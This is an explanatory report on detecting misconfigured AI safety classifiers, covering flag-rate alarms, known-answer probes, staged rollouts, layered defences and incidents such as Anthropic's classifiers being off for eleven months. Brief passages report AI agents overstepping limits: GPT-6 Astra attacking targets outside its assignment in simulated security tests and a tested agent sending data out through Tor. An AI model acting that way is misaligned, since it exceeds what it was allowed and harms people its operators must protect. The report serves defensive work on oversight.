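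| Share flagged in each category, and share blocked | A raised threshold; a missing category; annotate-only mode |
| Filter errors and timeouts | An outage; a time limit that is too short |
| Classifier version and all the settings in force | A changed default; a retrained classifier; one policy replacing another |
| Who changed each setting, when, and who approved it | An unreviewed or hostile edit |
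| Users' reports of harmful content | Harm that all the checks missed |

The application should count requests where they arrive, not at the classifier. If the classifier does the counting, requests on a disconnected route are left out of the total, and the share of counted requests with a verdict stays at 100%. The blog essay *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) suggests that a separate service log each task and its configuration version before the task starts, so that software can later compare what went in with what came out. It also argues that logging should continue when someone turns off blocking.

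The version matters because a classifier can flag fewer requests after an improvement. Anthropic retrained Claude Fable 5's biology classifier so that far fewer harmless requests would trigger it. Without a record of that update, the drop in flags could look like a fault.

Some of these records exist only if the operator turns on logging. In Model Armor's floor settings, the administrator must select the option to log prompts, answers and filter results, according to Google Cloud. AWS tells customers to watch CloudTrail, its activity log, for alerts about invalid policies.

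### How large a drop has to be

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day and flags 1% of them, or 10,000. If every request had the same independent chance of being flagged, the daily number of flags would have a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100. If a route that produces 5% of the flags then lost its connection to the classifier, the daily number would fall by 500, or five standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a drop that large on about one day in 3.5 million.

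Real traffic varies much more than this. People write different things at weekends and after alarming news, and a single spammer can send hundreds of flagged messages in an hour. If the service's records show a standard deviation of 400 between comparable days, a loss of 500 is unremarkable, and an alarm set at three standard deviations below the average would go off only at a loss of 1,200. The operator therefore has to learn the normal range for each day of the week from past traffic on that day.

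Rare categories are harder to monitor. Suppose the same service flags 20 death threats a day on average, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. An alarm set to go off at 10 or fewer flags a day would go off falsely on 1.1% of days. If a fault halves the flags, the alarm goes off on 58% of days and has a 93% chance of going off at least once within three days. If the flags fall to zero, one day is enough to reveal the fault, because a working filter would have a day without flags only about once in 500 million days.

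A daily false-alarm rate of 1.1% means about four false alarms a year. A service with 13 such categories would get about one a week, and staff might start to ignore them. Weekly totals are more reliable. If a category averages 140 flags a week, an alarm set at 105 or fewer will go off falsely in about 0.1% of weeks and almost always detect a drop by half, but by then the fault may have lasted a week. An operator can use both, with a daily alarm for near-total losses and a weekly one for partial losses.

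### Why a fall in flags needs a second kind of evidence

At a threshold of 2.5, the messaging service from the worked example flags about 8,700 messages a day. Three very different events could each cut that to about 6,950:

| Event | Harmful messages that pass | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None (8,700 flags) | 2,500 | 6,200 |
| A route with a fifth of the traffic loses its filter | 3,000 | 4,940 |
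| Users send 70% fewer harmful messages | 750 | 6,200 |
| A retrained classifier makes 28% fewer mistakes on harmless messages | 2,500 | 4,450 |

The operator can detect the first event by sending known-answer probes through the live service, because the disconnected route lets them through. The probes don't reveal either of the other two events, because the filter still blocks them. The operator should exclude the probes from the traffic figures and make sure the service doesn't suspend the test accounts for sending them.

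People can distinguish the other two events by reading a random sample of flagged messages. In a sample of 400, about 115 would normally be harmful. That number falls to about 43 if users are behaving better and rises to about 144 if the classifier has improved. At 30 seconds per message, reading them takes a little over three hours.

A sample of passed messages helps less. Even a sample of 10,000 would contain about 30 harmful messages with the route disconnected and 25 with the better classifier, which is too small a difference to tell those cases apart. It would contain only eight with better-behaved users, so it could distinguish that case from the other two.

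### How long real faults lasted

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that some of the company's classifiers had been inactive for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the details. The classifiers were supposed to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, they didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no alerts reached reviewers.

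An alarm for falling flag rates wouldn't have caught this, because the classifiers had never run on that traffic, so the rate had always been zero. Either a per-platform count of exchanges that received a verdict or a single probe from a contractor's account should have revealed the gap on the first day.

Anthropic's previous risk report, in February 2026, didn't consider these platforms. The company now rates the risk in February as low, rather than very low, and says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describe the same cause and duration, but all these accounts rely on Anthropic's own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, review a different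 section as outsiders, based solely on the report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the reports but hasn't done so.

Anthropic learned of a second incident on the same platforms, this time from an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which for about two weeks gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no biological classifiers blocking content. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of hearing about it, so nearly all the exposure came before anyone at the company knew.

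Facebook engineers noticed a fault quickly but took about five months to fix it. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022) describes a leaked internal report on the company's "downranking", which makes certain posts less prominent in the News Feed. A bug introduced in 2019 began to have a noticeable effect in October 2021. The News Feed promoted posts from accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation instead of suppressing them, and views of those posts rose by as much as 30%. Facebook also failed to downrank probable nudity and violence.

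Facebook's engineers saw the surge that October but couldn't find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then kept returning until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022. Intermittent faults are hard to trace, as Cloudflare's engineers also found during their outage. The cause at Facebook was a bug, not a bad setting, but it had much the same effect as annotate-only mode, because the software didn't act on misinformation that Facebook had already identified.

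The leaked report and Meta's public statement differ on how serious the fault was. According to the report, as many as half of all News Feed views may have been exposed to "integrity risks". Meta confirmed the bug but described only "small, temporary increases" in its internal measures on five occasions, and said it didn't affect posts that qualified for deletion. *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) draws on The Verge's article, so all the public evidence comes from inside the company.

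Users publicized an Instagram fault in February 2025. Duffy's *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* reports that on Tuesday the 25th, users described a stream of recommended videos showing people being beaten or killed. CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* dates the users' reports a day later. Meta apologized and said it had fixed an "error". The Express Tribune's *Meta Apologizes for Surge of Graphic Content on Instagram Reels* (2025) dates this statement to Wednesday, while CBS News dates it to Thursday.

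Meta didn't explain what caused the error, and Instagram declined to reveal its scale, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025). Some users saw gore even with Instagram's sensitive-content control on its strictest setting. Many of the videos carried a "sensitive content" label, which suggests that Instagram had recognised them and the failure came later, when it recommended them. Only Meta can confirm this or say how long the error lasted before people complained. A later CBS News investigation found that violent videos were still easy to find on Instagram.

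### Releasing in stages and returning automatically

An operator can limit the harm from a bad setting by first applying each new setting to a small, randomly chosen group of users. If an engineer at the messaging service mistakenly raises the threshold from 2.5 to 3.5 for 1% of users, about 17 more harmful messages get through that day, instead of 1,700. The group's flags fall from about 87 to 10. Staff can compare the group with everyone else on the same day, which removes most of the variation caused by weekends and news.

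A small group of users can't reliably show a small change. With 1% of users, raising the threshold from 2.5 to 2.6 would reduce flags from 87 to about 69 a day, a drop that could be chance. With 10% of users, flags would fall from about 870 to 690, which is too large a drop to be chance. The operator should therefore move to the next stage only after the group has produced enough flags to detect the smallest loss that matters.

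Software can also restore the last good settings automatically, for example if fewer than 99% of requests get a verdict or a harmful probe gets through twice in a row. The "good" settings should be ones that passed the probes, since the previous settings may have been weak too. The saved copy needs to include the classifier version and any written policy as well as the thresholds. Restoring it can't bring back a model that the supplier has withdrawn.

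A sudden rise in blocks is riskier to reverse automatically. The new setting may be faulty, or there may be a real wave of abuse, as on Instagram in October 2023. If the abuse is real, relaxing the filter would remove protection when people most need it. The software can restore the old settings if the filter blocks harmless probes, but if the probes pass, a person should decide.

### Exceptions that expire

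People often weaken a filter for a good reason and then forget to restore it. A teacher might ask the school to relax the homework helper's violence filter for a two-week unit on the First World War. The school should record who asked, which classes the exception covers and when it ends, and the software should restore the filter automatically on that date.

An expiry date also limits how long an unnoticed mistake lasts. If Anthropic's internal flag had expired after a month without renewal, about 12 million exchanges would have gone unchecked at the average rate, instead of 133 million. Limiting where the flag could apply might have prevented the gap. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections.

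Some exceptions have a lasting purpose, and letting them expire automatically could do harm. If the psychiatric hospital's self-harm exception expired on a Sunday night, staff might find patient summaries blocked on Monday morning. The software should warn the exception's owner well beforehand. Renewal should require a fresh decision, because a monthly reminder that someone always dismisses provides little protection.

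### Checking what got through

Restoring the filter doesn't remove the harmful content that has already passed. If the messaging service's disconnected route went unnoticed for ten days, 2 million messages would pass unchecked, about 10,000 of them harmful. Running them through the restored filter would flag about 5,000 of the harmful messages and 12,400 harmless ones, which would take people about 145 hours to review. If the reviewers started with messages that score 3.5 or more, they would read about 2,050 in 17 hours, and about 1,590 of those would be harmful.

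Anthropic did this on a much larger scale, using its Claude Sonnet 5 model to look for harmful biological content in everything the contractors had written. According to The Next Web, the model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Sonnet 5 may have missed some harmful exchanges, and the manual review could not have caught them because it covered only transcripts the model had flagged.

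An operator's options for dealing with the content depend on where it went. A forum can take down a post. If someone has already read a threat, a messaging service can't undo that, but it can contact the recipient and act against the sender. If the homework helper missed a pupil's message about self-harm, someone should contact the pupil, even days later.

Anthropic could search eleven months of exchanges because it had kept the transcripts. A service that deletes messages after 30 days could search only the last month of a gap that long, so it needs alarms and probes that find faults well within 30 days.

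## How much layered defences protect against misconfiguration

Until staff notice that a filter is off, users depend on the application's other protections. Security engineers call this use of several protections layered defence, or defence in depth. How much the other layers help depends partly on whether the same mistake has disabled them too.

### The layers and their settings

| Layer | What can disable or weaken it | Who controls that |
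|---|---|---|
| The model's own trained refusals | Switching to another model; retraining | The model's developer, and whoever chooses or retrains the model |
| Provider protections that customers can't adjust | An exception made by the provider; a move to another provider | The provider |
| Input and output classifiers | Thresholds, switches, annotate-only mode, missing categories or routes, failing open | The application's developer or administrator |
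| A second classifier from another source | The same kinds of setting, in a separate product | Whoever manages that product, and its supplier |
| Limits on what the application can do | Wider permissions for tools, files or network access | The developer or the infrastructure team |
| Account monitoring | Logging turned off; alerts set too high or sent to nobody | Security staff at the provider or the operator |
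| Human review | The score that sends an item to reviewers; too few reviewers | The operator's moderation team |

No setting turns off a model's trained refusals, but the choice of model determines how strong they are. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 dangerous medical questions to 15 language models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, while UltraMedical, a version of the same model retrained on medical material, did so for 61.2%. A hospital that moved to UltraMedical for its clinical knowledge would lose most of this layer of defence without changing a safety setting. Another medical version gave unsafe answers to only 4.8%, so the method of retraining matters.

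Customers can't turn off Google's core protections, but providers can still make exceptions to protections like these. For example, developers can switch off their cyber classifiers for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a trusted testing partner, so that it can measure what a model can do without them.

Limits on what the application can do still work when every classifier misses something. If the homework helper has no tool for sending email, no prompt can make it email a pupil's files to a stranger. In August 2026 OpenAI announced limits of this kind for its most capable models, including restricted network and tool access and sandboxes (closed-off environments for running programs).

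Account monitoring and human review often depend on a classifier's flags. If the classifier is off, reviewers receive no flagged content and security staff get no alerts, so one setting has disabled three layers. User reports and random samples still reach reviewers.

An incident at AISI in July shows the value of monitoring that doesn't use the classifier. AISI was testing an AI agent that had internet access, with the developer's cyber classifiers turned off. AISI's security monitoring didn't prevent data from leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, but it detected the transfer, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes.

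### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose, using invented figures, that two layers are each inactive 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their faults are independent, both are inactive at once 1% of 1% of the time, which is 0.01%, or about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's inactive time comes from faults that disable both. Such a fault is a common-cause failure. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, a method that *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of checks on AI agents, also mentions. If each layer is inactive for a share p of the time and β is the shared fraction, then approximately:

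time both are inactive = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Shared faults disable both layers 0.1 × 1%, or 0.1%, of the time. Separate faults disable each layer for another 0.9% of the time, and these periods overlap by chance 0.008% of the time. Both layers are therefore inactive about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often as if all the faults were independent.

| Arrangement | Time with every layer inactive | Per year |
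|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1% | 88 hours |
| Two layers, nothing shared | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| Two layers, a tenth shared | 0.108% | 9.5 hours |
| Two layers, a twentieth shared | 0.059% | 5.2 hours |
| Three layers, the same tenth shared by all | 0.100% | 8.8 hours |
| Two layers with a tenth shared, plus a third with nothing in common | 0.001% | 6 minutes |

Adding a third layer that shares the others' causes of failure cuts unprotected time by about 40 minutes a year, because it reduces only the chance overlaps, which were already rare. Halving the shared fraction cuts unprotected time by more than four hours. Adding a third layer that has nothing in common with the others leaves only six minutes of it a year. Separate settings, owners and suppliers therefore matter more than the number of layers. In this example, shared causes account for most of the unprotected time once β is above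 about 1%.

An operator can estimate β from its past faults, but only roughly. If two of 20 recorded faults disabled both layers, the estimate is 10%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 1% to 32%. The 1% figure for each layer may also be optimistic. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the biological classifiers were inactive for eleven months, or 31% of a three-year period.

### Finding what the layers share

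Since the numbers are so uncertain, it is more useful to list what the layers have in common:

- **One switch.** Anthropic's internal flag, for example, turned off logging along with blocking.
- **One configuration file.** If the homework helper's input and output checks read their thresholds from the same file, an engineer who copies in a test version loosens both.
- **One supplier.** If both checks call the same moderation service, a retrained classifier or an outage affects both. Two products with different names may also contain the same classifier, so the operator has to ask.
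- **One administrator account.** Anyone who steals its password can weaken every layer it controls, and its rightful owner can do the same by mistake.
- **One route.** Two classifiers in the same gateway both miss an upload feature that bypasses the gateway.

Two layers can be weakened at once for the same reason, even if no single switch controls both. After a week of complaints about wrongful blocks, for example, two teams with separate accounts might both raise their blocking thresholds. A reviewer who sees both changes could ask one team to wait until the effect of the other's change is known.

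Protection also depends on how the operator's code combines the verdicts. If the code blocks content when either classifier flags it, one classifier can still block content when the other fails. Requiring both to flag it reduces wrongful blocks, but a failure in either classifier then disables the protection. With the figures above, this would leave the protection inactive about 1.9% of the time, nearly twice as often as with one classifier.

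Keeping the layers separate can be difficult. A school with one administrator can't give each layer a different owner, though it could require a colleague's approval for changes to the second layer. Using a second supplier means sending pupils' messages to another company. If separate teams manage the layers, each may assume that the other covers image uploads. An organisation can avoid some of these gaps by setting minimum protections centrally, but a mistake in those settings then affects every application.

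### Layers that miss the same content

Even classifiers that share no settings can fail together, because some harmful content is harder to recognise. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* cites Eckhardt and Lee's result that variation in the difficulty of cases is enough to make independently written versions of a program fail together.

The messaging service with 5,000 harmful messages a day has two classifiers that each catch half of them. If their misses were independent, 1,250 messages would get past both. But suppose half of the messages are blatant and each classifier catches 90% of those, while the other half are subtle and each catches 10%. If misses are independent within each group, 25 blatant messages and 2,025 subtle ones get past both, or 2,050 in all. The second classifier then stops 450 of the messages that the first missed, instead of 1,250.

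*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also reports that, of seven protections against jailbreaks, the six other than the guard classifier tended to fail on the same requests. Most of this overlap disappeared once the researchers controlled for how readily the unprotected model complied with each request. On its own, the guard classifier cut the success rate of the main attack from 74% to 3%. The next best protection cut it only to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. An operator using all seven could therefore lose most of the protection by misconfiguring the guard classifier.

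### The medical benchmark

Li and colleagues also measured how much an input filter adds to a model's own refusals. They ran five of the models on the 1,100 questions without a filter and then with each of three filters. Two were small guard models, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, and the third was OpenAI's moderation service. Another language model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

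Llama Guard and ShieldGemma blocked more than 98% of the dangerous questions, while OpenAI's service blocked 46%. If OpenAI's service had been equally likely to block questions the model would refuse and questions the model would answer unsafely, the service would have removed 46% of the unsafe answers. The last column gives the rates under this assumption.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no filter | With Llama Guard | With OpenAI's service | Expected with OpenAI's service |
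|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Med-V1-L3B | 11.0% | 0.0% | 9.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 0.1% | 18.5% | 11.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 0.1% | 22.9% | 21.0% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 0.1% | 34.0% | 33.4% |

OpenAI's service mostly blocked questions that the three most cautious models would have refused anyway. It helped the two least cautious models about as much as expected, because they answered many of the questions it blocked. An operator therefore can't predict a filter's benefit from its recall alone and has to test the filter with the model it will protect.

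The table also shows how much protection an operator loses when a filter is inactive. If Llama Guard were inactive 1% of the time, the average rate of unsafe answers would stay at about 0.1% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but rise to 0.7% with OpenBioLLM. Nearly all of OpenBioLLM's unsafe answers would then come from the periods when the filter was inactive.

Li and colleagues measured wrongful blocks with 1,000 harmless questions from a medical licensing exam. The appendix gives rates of 6.4% for Llama Guard and 1.3% for ShieldGemma, but the main text gives 7.4% and 5.3%. The appendix figures make ShieldGemma clearly the better choice for a clinic, but the difference is much smaller in the main text. Real patients also don't write like examiners, so a clinic should test both classifiers on its own patients' questions.

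The small differences between the low rates of unsafe answers aren't reliable either. The judging model agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a 200-question sample, so its judgments are too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. The falls from 61.8% and 38.9% to 0.1% are far too large for judging errors to explain.

A filter can also replace a better response with a worse one. Li and colleagues scored whether each response avoided dangerous detail while still giving useful guidance, such as advice to see a doctor. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 96.2% alone and 1.3% with Llama Guard in front of it, because the filter returned a stock refusal before the model could answer. Someone asking about a lethal dose may need a helpline number, so the stock refusal deserves as much care as the threshold.

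### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published figures on the drawbacks of two generations of its "constitutional classifiers", which it trains on artificial examples based on a written policy. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first generation raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000, or about 19 more refusals. It also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

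*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor that needs less computing. A "probe" checks every conversation using calculations the protected model has already made, so it adds almost no computing. It passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on live traffic, where it labelled requests but did not block them, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. It needed 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's version of the older system. If that version used as much computing as the 2025 paper reported, the new one adds less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

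In a million requests, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals, compared with 3,800 at 0.38%. The new design accounts for a small part of that drop, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system refused only 0.073%. These figures include correct refusals, so they aren't false-positive rates.

People Anthropic paid to attack the new system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result is encouraging but doesn't prove the new system is stronger.

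Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and a separate classifier made errors more independently of each other than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier reduced successful attacks much more than combining two classifiers. This supports choosing layers that work differently over adding more of the same kind.

However, a configuration mistake in the first stage can also weaken the second. The separate classifier examines only what the probe passes on, so if someone sets the probe's threshold too high, the classifier receives almost nothing. The probe also depends on the internal workings of one model, so engineers have to check or retrain it when they change the model. To detect these faults, an operator could also send the classifier a small random sample of the conversations that the probe didn't escalate.

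### GPT-6 Astra with the classifiers off

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that OpenAI's model sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment in simulated security tests with the cyber classifiers off. They think the safeguards would probably have blocked much of this behaviour, but they ran every test without them, so the results don't measure the classifiers' effect. Measuring it would require running the same scenarios under the same limits with the classifiers on.

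The results show that the model's training wasn't enough protection by itself in those simulations. AISI also disabled the safeguards in a later test on a simulated company network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Testing without safeguards is a sensible way to measure a model's abilities, but it doesn't show customers how well the whole product works.

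### What the extra layers cost

Two checks that take 200 and 300 milliseconds delay a message by 500 milliseconds if they run one after the other, or by 300 if they run together. If each check times out on 0.2% of messages and the service refuses a message when any check times out, adding the second check also raises refusals from timeouts from 2,000 to about 4,000 per million messages. A backup classifier that runs only during outages avoids most of the added delay.

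When either of two filters can block a question, more harmless questions may be blocked. If a clinic used both Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, they would block between 6.4% and 7.7% of harmless questions on the appendix's figures, or between 7.4% and 12.7% on the main text's. Llama Guard alone missed only 15 of the 1,100 dangerous questions, so the second filter would catch at most 15 more. Its main benefit would come when Llama Guard was off. A clinic could get some of that benefit more cheaply by sending Llama Guard a few test questions with known answers every hour.

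Teams may also relax one layer because they have another, as Google advises for developers with their own moderation. That can be reasonable for duplicate filters that mostly produce complaints, but the relaxed layer may then no longer catch harmful content that the other one misses.

Suppose the messaging service has two filters that each catch 90% of harmful messages and miss them independently. Together they let through 50 of the 5,000 harmful messages a day. If the team relaxes the second filter until it catches only 50%, 250 get through. If the first filter is also off for a day, 2,500 get through, compared with 500 if the second filter had kept its old threshold. The team could reduce this risk by having software restore that threshold whenever the first filter stops returning verdicts.

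A broken filter may also go unfixed for longer, because the model's refusals can hide the fault. Suppose this raises the share of time the filter is inactive from 1% to 10%, while the model's refusals still fail 1% of the time. Even if the two layers fail independently, both would be inactive 0.1% of the time, ten times as often as before.
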